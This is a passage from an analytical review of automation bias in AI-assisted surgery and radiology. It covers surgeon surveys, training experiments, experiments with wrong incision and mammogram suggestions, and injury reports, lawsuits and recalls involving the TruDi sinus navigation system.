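These experiments grew partly out of a survey reported in *Automation in Surgery*, in which Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues asked surgeons about ordinary navigation systems, which never stop the instrument. They sent five questionnaires to the clinical heads at each of 292 hospitals, who passed them to colleagues with experience of navigation. Of the 112 hospitals that replied, 18 reported only that they did not use navigation. The other 94 returned completed questionnaires from 213 surgeons, about 15% of the 1,460 sent out. All of these surgeons used navigation and their superiors had picked them, so the sample probably leans towards people who like it.

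Most of them trusted their systems but still checked them. About four in five said they tested the calibration repeatedly during long operations, and nearly 97% did so before a critical step. Calibration matches the scan to the patient's position, and that match can slip without the screen showing it.

A minority of the surgeons surveyed showed signs of overreliance. Forty-two (about 20%) said they made no further checks after calibrating the system before the operation. Seven (3%) did not check even before a critical step. Fifteen (7%) said they would follow the system if it contradicted their own assessment of where the instrument was.

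The 20% figure is the one most likely to be quoted and the hardest to interpret, because skipping a check is a lapse in procedure that a surgeon can make while still watching the anatomy closely. Following the screen against one's own judgement is much closer to automation bias. Only 7% admitted to that, but people who trust a machine too much are badly placed to report it. These answers are also predictions of behaviour. An experiment can show surgeons wrong advice and record what they do, as researchers have since done with AI incision suggestions in gallbladder surgery.

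On average, the surgeons felt sure they would quickly notice a malfunction, and only ten expressed doubts. This confidence also calls for caution, because participants in Cho and colleagues' spine-surgery experiments judged alignment errors unreliably even when looking for them. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues recommend making calibration checks compulsory, which seems right because the surgeons who most need the checks are the least likely to think of them.

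Workload shifted much as it did for the trainees in Suzuki's study. With navigation, the surgeons reported less effort and frustration but more mental demand and time pressure, and overall workload stayed the same. *Image-guided navigation* (Manzey, Röttger and colleagues, 2009), the journal version of the survey, attributes the extra mental demand and time pressure to inexperienced users.

The surgeons also rated their situation awareness as higher with navigation. The systems and measures differed, which could explain why awareness of the anatomy seemed to fall in the drill-stop experiment. A navigation screen gives surgeons more information when they want it, whereas a drill stop gives them a reason not to look for it. Surgeons rating their own awareness also can't account for what they failed to notice, which is why the drill-stop experiment used test questions with right and wrong answers.

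The surgeons did not think navigation was eroding their own ability to find their way around the anatomy, but they thought it would make that ability harder for novices to develop. No study had yet tested whether they were right.

### Training with the drill stop and operating without it

The Berlin and Leipzig team ran that test with 21 medical students. After two introductory sessions, every student performed a mastoidectomy without assistance. Ten then practised five times without the drill stop and 11 practised five times with it. Each practice session lasted about 90 minutes, and afterwards the students compared their work with a model of a perfect result. Finally, everyone operated without assistance again. If the drill stop had prevented learning, the group that trained with it should have done worse in this last operation.

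The team expected that outcome but did not find it. Both groups became faster. Before training, the unassisted group caused one injury and the assisted group caused two, but neither group caused any in the final test. Across all students, average reported workload fell from 9.8 to 6.7. Students answered an average of 2.0 of the three anatomy questions correctly, up from 1.1, and their estimates of the remaining time were off by about 2 minutes, down from 11. None of these gains depended significantly on how the students had trained.

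The result is encouraging, but the experiment was too small to rule out even serious harm. A simple comparison of 10 people with 11 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a training effect. For a difference of half a standard deviation, usually considered medium-sized, the chance is about one in five. Detecting a difference that size reliably would take about 64 students in each group.

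The researchers acknowledge the small sample but argue that the differences between the groups were tiny. This is true of most measures, but not of drilling quality. The group that trained without the drill stop received better marks overall, although this average includes the test before training and so may reflect who happened to be in which group. The difference in how much the groups' marks changed was not significant, but its size (an eta squared, or share of variation explained, of 0.14) is large by the usual convention. A bigger study might have confirmed this difference or shown it to be noise.

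The absence of injuries is weaker evidence still. If one in five students trained with the drill stop would injure something when operating without it, a group of eleven would still have no injuries about 9% of the time. The final test also used a skull with standard anatomy. In the earlier experiment, the injuries occurred on skulls with an exposed vein, where a student who had never learned to protect the vein would be most likely to cut it. The assisted group had worked on that anatomy only once, in practice with the drill stop on.

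There are also good reasons why a drill stop might do little harm to learning. The students still held the drill, looked directly at the bone and decided where to cut. The researchers compare the system to training wheels, since it blocked dangerous movements as students made them and so may have taught them where the limits were. They expect more trouble in keyhole surgery, where trainees see less clearly and have more reason to rely on the navigation screen. They studied only the first few operations of a learner's career.

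Almost none of these protections would exist for a trainee who watched a robot do the drilling. She would see the correct path but would not feel the resistance of the bone, choose a direction or make the small mistakes that the drill stop corrected. The experiment supports letting novices practise with a machine that limits their movements, but not letting them learn by watching one that makes the movements for them. The same concern about learning by watching arises when trainees sit at a robotic console while someone else operates.

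### Newer measurements in robotic surgery

Researchers have since adapted the old measures to surgery and tried to replace questionnaires with sensors. SURG-TLX, a surgical version of NASA-TLX, keeps mental demand, physical demand and time pressure but replaces the other three scales with task complexity, situational stress and distractions. Nagyné Elek and Haidegger (2022), in *Next in Surgical Data Science*, note that few studies of robotic surgery have used it. The new scales suit an operating room, where people talk, alarms sound and patients bleed. But SURG-TLX drops the frustration scale, which produced the clearest workload result in the drill-stop experiment. If the experiment had used SURG-TLX, participants might have reported the false stops as distractions, or the effect might have mostly disappeared.

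Nagyné Elek and Haidegger also tried to estimate workload without asking participants to rate it. Seven people performed 20 practice operations on a model gallbladder made of balloons, in which an artery leaked while others talked and made noise. Software learned to predict the participants' SURG-TLX ratings from the movements of the instruments and the forces on the model. It classified time pressure correctly in 85% of cases, and mental demand and stress in 75%. These results are promising for a first attempt, but the software learned from the participants' own ratings, so it can't correct for anything they misjudged. Since nearly everyone performed the task three times, it may also partly have learned to recognise individuals.

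This approach has a more fundamental problem under supervised autonomy, because it relies on a stressed surgeon moving her instruments differently. When a robot moves them, the motion data contain no information about the surgeon until she takes over.

Heart signals don't have this limitation. In *The physiology of intraoperative error*, D'Ambrosia, Aronoff-Spencer and colleagues (2023) recorded electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, from 15 surgical trainees and five graduate students on a da Vinci simulator. Software checked every frame of video for errors, at 30 frames a second, so the researchers could compare heart activity during errors with heart activity the rest of the time. These measurements were more precise than those of the Berlin and Leipzig team, which had only averages for whole phases of an operation and a few blood-pressure readings.

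The differences were statistically significant but extremely small. During errors, heartbeats came 0.15% closer together, or about a thousandth of a second at 75 beats a minute. With thousands of overlapping measurements from each person, a difference can be statistically significant even when it is too small to be useful. Two measures of the variation between heartbeats fell by 3.1% and 1.2%, which usually indicates stress, but a third signal rose by 5.5%, which usually indicates calm. A fourth fell by 1.4% according to the paper's summary but rose by 1.4% according to its results section.

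The measures of variation also covered the previous 30 seconds, so a reading taken during an error largely described the time before it. These measures fell during errors in the best-scoring third of participants and rose in the worst-scoring third. An alarm based on these signals would be of little use to an individual surgeon. Even a much stronger signal might not help a supervisor, because people in this study were making the errors themselves. A surgeon who fails to notice a robot's error has no reaction to it that could show in her heartbeat.

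Eye tracking looks better suited to someone whose hands are idle. Nagyné Elek and Haidegger list eye movements among the signals researchers use to study stress, and Ficarella and colleagues looked for separate eye-movement signs of disengagement and falling vigilance in their autopilot experiment. In the drill-stop experiments, an eye tracker could have recorded how long participants looked at the navigation screen after each false stop. With an autonomous robot, eye tracking could show whether the surgeon looked at a clip before it closed, but not whether she had realised that the clip was on the wrong tube. To find that out, researchers would have to stage the error, freeze the task and ask her.

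## Wrong AI incision suggestions in robotic gallbladder surgery

Only 7% of the surgeons in the German survey said they would follow a navigation system that contradicted their own assessment. Morais, Godbole, Filicori and colleagues (2026) tested whether surgeons accept wrong advice, in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. Nineteen surgeons judged overlays that suggested where to cut on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. The overlays were mock-ups, not the output of a working AI. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of the paper, the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

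Cutting in the wrong place is one of the main dangers of gallbladder surgery. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that attributed 97% mainly to a visual illusion. Typically, the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the small duct that leads out of the gallbladder. Software that marks the anatomy might prevent this. One such program, GoNoGoNet, colours safe areas green and unsafe areas red on a monitor during live operations, according to a trial registration reproduced on Syfrah. In a small video-based test, similar warning zones helped surgeons choose a safe incision, but Cosma and colleagues found no study in which such software reduced injuries.

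Researchers can't ethically give surgeons wrong advice during a real operation, and injury reports from navigated sinus surgery don't show how often surgeons ignored bad guidance. Still frames make the experiment safe, but surgeons can't pull the tissue aside, move the camera or wait for further dissection to make the anatomy clearer. They might therefore catch more wrong suggestions in an operation than in the experiment.

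### Accepting wrong advice and being changed by it

A surgeon who accepted a wrong overlay might have picked the same spot without it. To rule out this possibility in research on pathologists, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) counts an error as automation bias only if the pathologist was right unaided, then gave a wrong answer after receiving wrong AI advice.

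STITCHES says the surgical experiment had two phases, but does not explain what happened in each or report where the surgeons chose to cut without the overlays. The overlays could have caused anywhere from none to all of the 43 errors, depending on how often the surgeons would have cut in the same wrong place without them. The 60.6% measures how often surgeons failed to reject wrong advice, and is only an upper limit on how often that advice changed a good decision into a bad one.

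Nineteen surgeons judging 20 frames would produce 380 judgements, but the published percentages imply only 231, made up of 71 wrong overlays and 160 correct ones, of which the surgeons accepted 123. It is unclear why the other 149 judgements are missing. The 60.6% would be close to a true measure of automation bias if the researchers left out frames on which a surgeon's own choice already matched the overlay, but not if they left out frames for technical reasons.

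Doctors who have already answered correctly seem to follow wrong advice less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, once alone and once with AI support. Wrong advice led them to change a correct answer at a rate of 7%. An older study of a computerised diagnostic system, cited in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, found that clinicians abandoned their own correct decision in 6% of cases. Both figures are probably percentages of all cases, including those where the advice was right. The closest surgical equivalent is 19% (43 of 231 judgements), which still includes mistakes the surgeons would have made anyway.

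Advice that agrees with a doctor's mistake can also do harm, because it removes a reason to think again. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) calls this confirmation bias. It cites a study in which almost no physicians revised a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. The harm to the patient is the same whether the AI causes the mistake or confirms it, but the remedies differ. A better display might help if the overlay changed the surgeon's mind, but if she had already misread the anatomy, she needs a second opinion that does not share her mistake.

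### How well surgeons told right advice from wrong

Acceptance rates reflect both how well surgeons can tell correct overlays from wrong ones and how willing they are to accept overlays in general. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two. The theory assumes that each overlay seems correct to the surgeon to some degree. Correct overlays give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so those from correct and wrong overlays form two overlapping bell curves. The surgeon accepts any overlay whose impression is stronger than her threshold.

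Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. To calculate it, one converts each acceptance rate into a position on a standard bell curve (its z value) and subtracts:

d′ = z(0.769) − z(0.606) = 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47

A d′ of zero would mean that the surgeons accepted right and wrong advice equally often. At 0.47, a surgeon who saw one correct and one wrong overlay side by side would pick the correct one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the 231 judgements are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, and even 0.8 would be poor for a safety check. The true uncertainty is probably greater because each surgeon contributed several judgements.

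The surgeons accepted about 72% of the overlays, and about 69% were correct, so overall they trusted the overlays only slightly too much. But they were poor at choosing which ones to trust. Their judgements were right 65.4% of the time, less than the 69% they would have achieved by accepting every overlay. Accepting everything would still be a bad policy in an operation, because a surgeon who accepts a wrong suggestion may cut a bile duct, whereas rejecting a correct one usually loses only a little time.

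### What happens when the AI is wrong less often

Almost a third of the overlays in these judgements were wrong, and nobody would use such an AI in an operating room. Suppose instead that an AI errs in 5% of cases and surgeons accept right and wrong suggestions at the same rates as in the experiment. Out of 1,000 suggestions, the results would be roughly these:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
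| 950 correct suggestions | 730 | 220 |
| 50 wrong suggestions | 30 | 20 |

About 3% of all suggestions would be both wrong and accepted. Of the suggestions the surgeon accepted, about 4% would be wrong, compared with 5% of all suggestions before her review. She would also reject 11 correct suggestions for every wrong one she caught. If each operation involved ten separate suggestions, she would accept at least one wrong suggestion in about a quarter of operations, although many of those wrong suggestions might do no harm.

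But acceptance would probably not stay the same. A surgeon who has seen hundreds of good suggestions has reason to lower her threshold for accepting them. If she came to accept 95% of the correct ones and her sensitivity remained 0.47, she would also accept about 88% of the wrong ones. Then 4.4% of all suggestions would be wrong and accepted, and she would catch only six of the 50 errors. Her growing trust would be reasonable, since the AI would usually be right, but it would make her a weaker safeguard. Her sensitivity might also fall, because people find it hard to keep looking for something they almost never see.

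Other differences between the experiment and an operation could raise or lower acceptance of wrong suggestions. A real AI is likely to make more mistakes where inflammation or unusual anatomy also makes the surgeon unsure. Urgency may also increase acceptance. In Aubreville's experiment, automation bias was not more frequent under time pressure, but the experts' estimates moved further towards the AI's advice.

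Responsibility for a patient may make people more careful. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts worked on realistic tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that found it used paid online participants who had little reason to check the advice. The surgical experiment falls between these two kinds of study, since its participants were experts but no patient depended on their answers.

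Another difference probably makes a supervised robot's errors harder to stop. The experiment required surgeons to judge the overlays, whereas SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, carries on unless somebody objects. A surgeon who is still undecided has therefore in effect accepted its next action.

### Radiologists and wrong mammogram advice

Experiments on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, provide more evidence about who follows wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

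When the AI's suggestions were correct, readers chose the right category for a mammogram about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were right only 45.5% of the time, those with moderate experience 24.8% and the least experienced 19.8%, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how accurate the same readers would have been alone. Correct suggestions account for some of the 80%, so the gap between the two conditions overstates the harm from wrong ones.

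Pesapane and colleagues (2026) added an unaided reading. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times: without AI, with AI suggestions, and with suggestions plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the suggestions by one BI-RADS category, a plausible mistake.

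With ordinary AI suggestions, readers who saw the altered advice before deciding followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). Readers who decided first changed a correct rating to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The second figure is more striking because it bears closely on the question the surgical summary leaves unanswered, and it is far higher than the 7% in pathology. One reason may be that choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is a matter of judgement, so a radiologist could move by one category without feeling that she had abandoned her view.

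Experience made less difference here. The least experienced pair of radiologists followed altered advice in 41.7% of cases when they saw it first, and the most experienced pair did so in 30.0%. Each pair judged 60 such cases, so the gap is seven cases, which could easily be due to chance. Together with Dratsch's larger differences, this suggests that experience only partly protects doctors. Aubreville also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But experts who felt more confident about their AI-assisted answers relied on it more, so a surgeon's confidence would be a poor sign that she had checked the advice.

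An AI can also mislead by failing to mark something. In a Nottingham study (Pesapane, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*), Adnan Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes as they read mammograms with and without AI. The test set contained 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a cancer and 14 on which it raised a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI missed the cancer, the share of cancers that the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39% (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). The readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

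This is closer to supervising a robot than judging a suggested incision is, because the surgeon has to notice a problem the robot has not flagged. The result also suggests that wrong advice can affect where people look as well as what they decide. If a surgeon never looks at the second layer of bowel, she cannot use her experience to judge whether the needle caught it.

These experiments contained far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate, so their rates are not estimates of everyday practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women in the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without it. Mammogram readers who are vulnerable to wrong advice can still do better overall when most of the advice is right. Surgeons need the same kind of trial to know whether incision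 overlays help, because that depends on how often the AI errs and how much damage each accepted error does.

### Explaining the AI's advice

In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists followed altered advice about half as often when they had heatmaps. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the advice first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they saw it second. The least experienced radiologists improved most. This is the best result for any of the proposed remedies, but the heatmaps came in the third session, after the radiologists had read the mammograms twice and had some experience of the AI, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The adjusted analysis also suggests a smaller effect, with an odds ratio of 0.56, which would lower the original rate of 36% to about 24%.

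Other experiments offer less support for explanations. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's heatmaps and verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained almost as much from correct feedback but lost 9.6 points from wrong feedback. Heatmaps did not stop them from abandoning correct answers. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study with 15 mammograms, radiologists tended to follow wrong suggestions however much explanation they received.

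An explanation can also make a bad suggestion more convincing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which cardiac surgeons rated answers to complex surgical cases from five AI language models. After seeing an expert's answer, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable. Leon and colleagues concluded that the surgeons had been too ready to accept reasoning that sounded plausible but was wrong.

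An explanation of an incision overlay would be useful only if it gave the surgeon something she could check against the tissue. If the AI labelled the tube it had identified as the gallbladder's duct, she could trace that tube and see whether it leads to the gallbladder. A heatmap might show only that the AI had focused on the right area, and the AI could do that and still confuse the two ducts.

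### Warning doctors that the AI makes mistakes

The same mammography pilot study tested whether videos about medical AI affected whether radiologists followed its wrong suggestions. Some radiologists watched a video about the AI's pitfalls and limits, some watched one about its strengths, and others watched a mixture or no video. The videos had little effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

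Signal detection theory helps explain why a general warning achieves so little. Such a warning can make a surgeon more reluctant to accept any suggestion, but it does not help her see which ones are wrong. If the surgeons in the incision experiment had raised their thresholds enough to halve their acceptance of wrong overlays, with d′ still at 0.47, they would have accepted only about 48% of the correct ones, and the AI would have been of little use to them.

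A warning attached to a particular suggestion might work better. In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposed showing the probability of each output. This would help if the AI were less confident when it was wrong, but it would make a confident mistake look more trustworthy. Cosma and colleagues also recommend that the software show nothing when the image is poor or the AI is too uncertain. They advise against displays that seem to authorise a cut, which is a reason for caution about green safe zones. A surgeon can easily take green as permission to cut, even if the software has only failed to recognise a duct.

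### Training doctors to expect errors

Training in AI literacy does not fully protect doctors against wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which such advice misled physicians who had received this training. All of the physicians had received it, so the trial could not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Practice with actual AI mistakes seems more promising than general lessons about AI, because it could help surgeons recognise wrong suggestions. Cosma and colleagues recommend that training include both false alarms and missed structures. Pesapane and colleagues suggest teaching from cases where doctor and AI disagree, and having doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's. Recording it first would at least document the doctor's unaided opinion, but it may not stop doctors from deferring to the AI. In Pesapane and colleagues' own experiment, readers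 who decided first deferred to the AI almost as often as readers who saw its advice first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI were also less likely to correct them. A surgeon can reject an incision overlay by cutting somewhere else. To reject an autonomous robot's action, she has to stop the arm, possibly with a clip half closed, and then finish the step herself, so she has a stronger reason to let a doubtful action go ahead.

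## Injury reports involving the TruDi sinus navigation system

Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System in sinus operations, where a misleading display can lead them to steer an instrument towards the brain, an eye or a major artery. The medical-device company Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi in 2021. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight reports of problems with TruDi before the update and has received at least 100 since.

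Surgeons using TruDi move every instrument themselves, as with other navigation systems, so the reports are relevant to surgeons' ability to notice when a machine is wrong, but not to their ability to take over control from it.

### What TruDi shows the surgeon

A sinus surgeon works through the nostrils with an endoscope and thin instruments, and often cannot see behind the next wall of bone. TruDi shows the surgeon where the tip of an instrument is on a scan taken before the operation. According to the FDA clearance summary republished by Innolitics, a pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the computer calculates the tip's position from that current. Staff use a probe to match the patient's face to the scan, a step called registration, and a tracker on the forehead compensates for head movement. The screen shows the tip as an icon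 on the scan and updates it ten times a second.

The icon can appear in the wrong place if there is a fault in the sensor, the registration, the forehead tracker or the software. The system's specified accuracy is 2 mm, but this is a root mean square, a kind of average, so individual errors can be larger. In a simulated procedure the error was about 1.2 mm. The FDA cleared version 3 in July 2023 without data from patients.

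The 2021 update had two main features, according to Acclarent (2021). TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument approaches them. TruPath calculates the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone.

Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about the location of their instruments. The older tracking technology calculates that location, and TruSeg and TruPath, as described, do not. If TruSeg failed, the surgeon would see a mislabelled structure or miss an alert, and if TruPath failed, she would see a bad route.

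Machine learning could still have contributed. The update might have introduced a fault elsewhere in the software, or surgeons might have checked the anatomy less carefully because they relied on the alerts, in which case the AI would have contributed to an injury without making an error. The alerts also depend on the tracking, so a single tracking fault can make both the display and the alerts wrong. If the instrument tip is 5 mm closer to the brain than the icon shows, the alert comes 5 mm too late.

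### What the report counts can and cannot show

In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Spinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

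Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. The company said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and the alleged injuries.

The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, from fewer than three to about 25. That increase is too large to be chance, but it could have happened because surgeons used TruDi in nine times as many operations. The public figures don't include the number of operations, so nobody can use them to calculate the rate of reports per operation. Use probably grew, since TruDi was a new product and Acclarent kept adding instruments, such as the shaver blade covered in *J&J MedTech launches new sinus procedure tool at Mount Sinai* (Becker's Hospital Review). Reporting may have changed too, because a recall notice in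 2023 asked hospitals to report problems by telephone.

The share of reports that involved an injury hardly changed, from one in eight before the update to about one in ten after it. This is consistent with wider use of the device or more willingness to report problems, but also with a device that became less reliable in every respect. Only one injury was reported before the update, which is too few for a useful comparison.

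The reports are unverified. The FDA cautions that they often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own. A report about an AI-enabled device may also have nothing to do with its AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about AI-enabled devices, and only 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The Tom's Hardware headline *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* therefore goes beyond the evidence.

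In 2017, the year before TruDi's launch, the FDA warned that position errors in surgical navigation systems had led to deaths and serious injuries, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017). The agency had not found any one system riskier than the others.

*Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) covers 1,565 FDA reports about sinus navigation systems. Imprecision accounted for 427 of the 1,834 device problems, and 14 patients had spinal fluid leaks. The odds of a leak were 16.5 times higher with imprecision than with other device problems, though the 95% confidence interval runs from under 4 to 74. Reporting bias may explain some of this link, since a surgeon who has caused a leak has a reason to look for a fault in the navigation. Surgeons were more likely to abandon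 navigation when it was imprecise, so some of them did notice the imprecision.

The TruDi injury reports can't show what proportion of wrong displays surgeons catch. Surgeons who notice an error and carry on without the screen may never report it. If they miss the error, the patient may be unharmed, or the surgeon may record an injury as an ordinary complication. To estimate how well surgeons supervise the system, researchers would need to know how often the display was wrong, including when it caused no harm.

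### Erin Ralph's operation and the lawsuits

Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in Fort Worth, Texas, on 23 June 2022, a date that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) takes from a court filing. The procedure involves inflating a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus so that it drains better. According to the lawsuit, her surgeon was using TruDi to confirm where his instruments were. Her stroke became apparent after she left the hospital. She spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain, according to a fundraising appeal cited by Reuters.

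Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, and that damage to a carotid artery, one of the main arteries supplying the brain, caused a blood clot. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them.

Justice Walker (2024) recounts in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* that Ralph, in her first court petition, wanted to find out whether her injury came from negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves, or a defect in the navigation device, particularly its AI. Her lawyer told the trial court that the nerve monitoring seemed to have worked properly and that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery."

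If that is accurate, the surgeon had lost situation awareness, but the reason is not clear from the statement. He might have trusted a wrong display, overlooked a correct one, or misread the anatomy in the endoscope. Reuters could not examine the records because they are under a protective order.

The trial court allowed Ralph to question an Acclarent representative before suing, but the appeals court reversed that decision in June 2024. It held that she had not shown why she needed the testimony at that stage, and it did not decide whether TruDi was defective. She then sued in Dallas County. In January 2025, her lawyers asked the court to make the surgeon, who was not then a party to the case, hand over evidence.

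Donna Fernihough's federal lawsuit concerns a balloon operation that the same surgeon performed on 19 May 2023, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026). She alleges that a carotid artery ruptured and that she had a stroke the same day. Her suit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, despite a warning from the surgeon about unresolved problems. Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning. The 80% figure is hard to interpret unless we know what it measures, since mislabelling a patch of harmless bone is much less serious than misplacing an artery. The surgeon was also a paid consultant to Acclarent and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024.

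Acclarent denies Fernihough's allegations too, and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Both lawsuits were continuing in February 2026, and no later ruling on what caused either stroke has come to light. Later injury counts may be even harder to interpret, because law firms are now looking for clients. Morgan & Morgan, for example, offers free case reviews in *Dangerous Medical Device Recall* to patients who had complications after TruDi operations.

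### The 2023 recall and two later ones

Acclarent began a recall on 21 September 2023 because TruDi could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists leaks of spinal fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences. The fault affected two curette models used with version 2.3.1 of the software, and the recall covered 141 units. Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the curettes with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2.

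The FDA gives the cause of the recall as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. A connection is still possible because the machine-learning features are also software, but a fault limited to one type of instrument suggests a problem with how the program handled that instrument. The recall also does not obviously explain the strokes, because both lawsuits concern balloon operations. However, Acclarent's recall notice described a software fault that could cause some of the same injuries as those in the reports, so Integra's reply is too sweeping if it means that nothing links TruDi to possible harm.

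Two later recalls involved similar errors with different causes. In July 2024, Integra recalled 265 suction instruments because incorrect calibration could make the displayed position of the tip differ from its real position, according to RegDataLab (2024), a database of recall records. In October 2025, it recalled 1,198 instrument adapters because some versions might not meet the specified accuracy when combined with certain patient trackers, according to the notice reproduced in RegDataLab (2025). AI does not appear in either stated reason. Software changes, bad calibration and mismatched parts can all make the system show an instrument in the wrong place, so a wrong position is poor evidence of an AI error.

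### What a surgeon could have checked

In 2017, the FDA advised surgeons to check the navigation throughout the operation by placing the tip of the instrument on a landmark they can identify and comparing the tip's real position with the one on the screen. If the two still disagree after troubleshooting, such as resetting the system, the surgeon should stop relying on the navigation.

The curette recall suggests that surgeons should repeat the test with every instrument. A surgeon who checked the system with a correctly calibrated probe and then picked up an affected curette would have been reassured by the check, but the display would have shown the curette in the wrong place. The choice of landmark matters too. Registration uses the face, and its errors can be larger deep in the head, so a good match at the front of the nose does not guarantee one in the sphenoid sinus, which lies far back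 beside the carotid arteries. The bone over those arteries can be less than a millimetre thick, so even an error within TruDi's specification could matter there.

A surgeon cannot touch an artery to test the navigation display, so near the most dangerous structures she has to combine a recent check on nearby bone with what she sees through the endoscope. Some surgeons in the German navigation survey admitted skipping such checks.

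Tracking errors would be harder to catch if an autonomous robot used the same position data. If the tracking were off by 4 mm, the robot would move its instrument to the wrong place, but the screen would show the instrument where the plan required. The supervising surgeon could catch the error only with information that did not depend on the tracking, such as the endoscope picture, and she would not be able to feel the instrument against bone.

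### Recordings that could separate device error from overreliance

Investigators would need to reconstruct where the instrument was, what the screen showed and what else the surgeon could see. The endoscope video and a scan taken after the injury could help with the real position. A synchronised recording of the navigation screen would show the displayed one, along with any labels and alerts. They would also need the software version, the raw sensor data, and the time and result of every accuracy check. Together, these could distinguish cases that look the same in an injury report:

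| Displayed position | Other recorded evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The screen showed the tip close to the artery | The surgeon missed or misread the display |
| Correct | A label was wrong or an expected alert did not sound | AI or alert error, possibly with overreliance |
| Wrong | The endoscope view and accuracy checks gave no warning | Device error that the surgeon could hardly have caught |
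| Wrong | The endoscope view or a check contradicted the screen | Device error and overreliance |

Eye tracking or a recording of the conversation in the room would help with the first and last rows. Either could help show whether the surgeon never looked at the contradictory evidence or saw it and trusted the screen anyway, two problems that need different solutions.

Such recordings can change the assessment of a complaint. After the FDA received 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms, Medtronic reviewed every episode and concluded that the device had missed only one. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it had recorded episodes to review. The TruDi cases may have left much less evidence. According to the clearance summary, version 2 did not support archiving patient data. That feature was new in version 3, which the FDA cleared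 two months after Fernihough's operation. Unless the hospitals recorded the navigation screen separately, there may be no record of what either surgical team saw.

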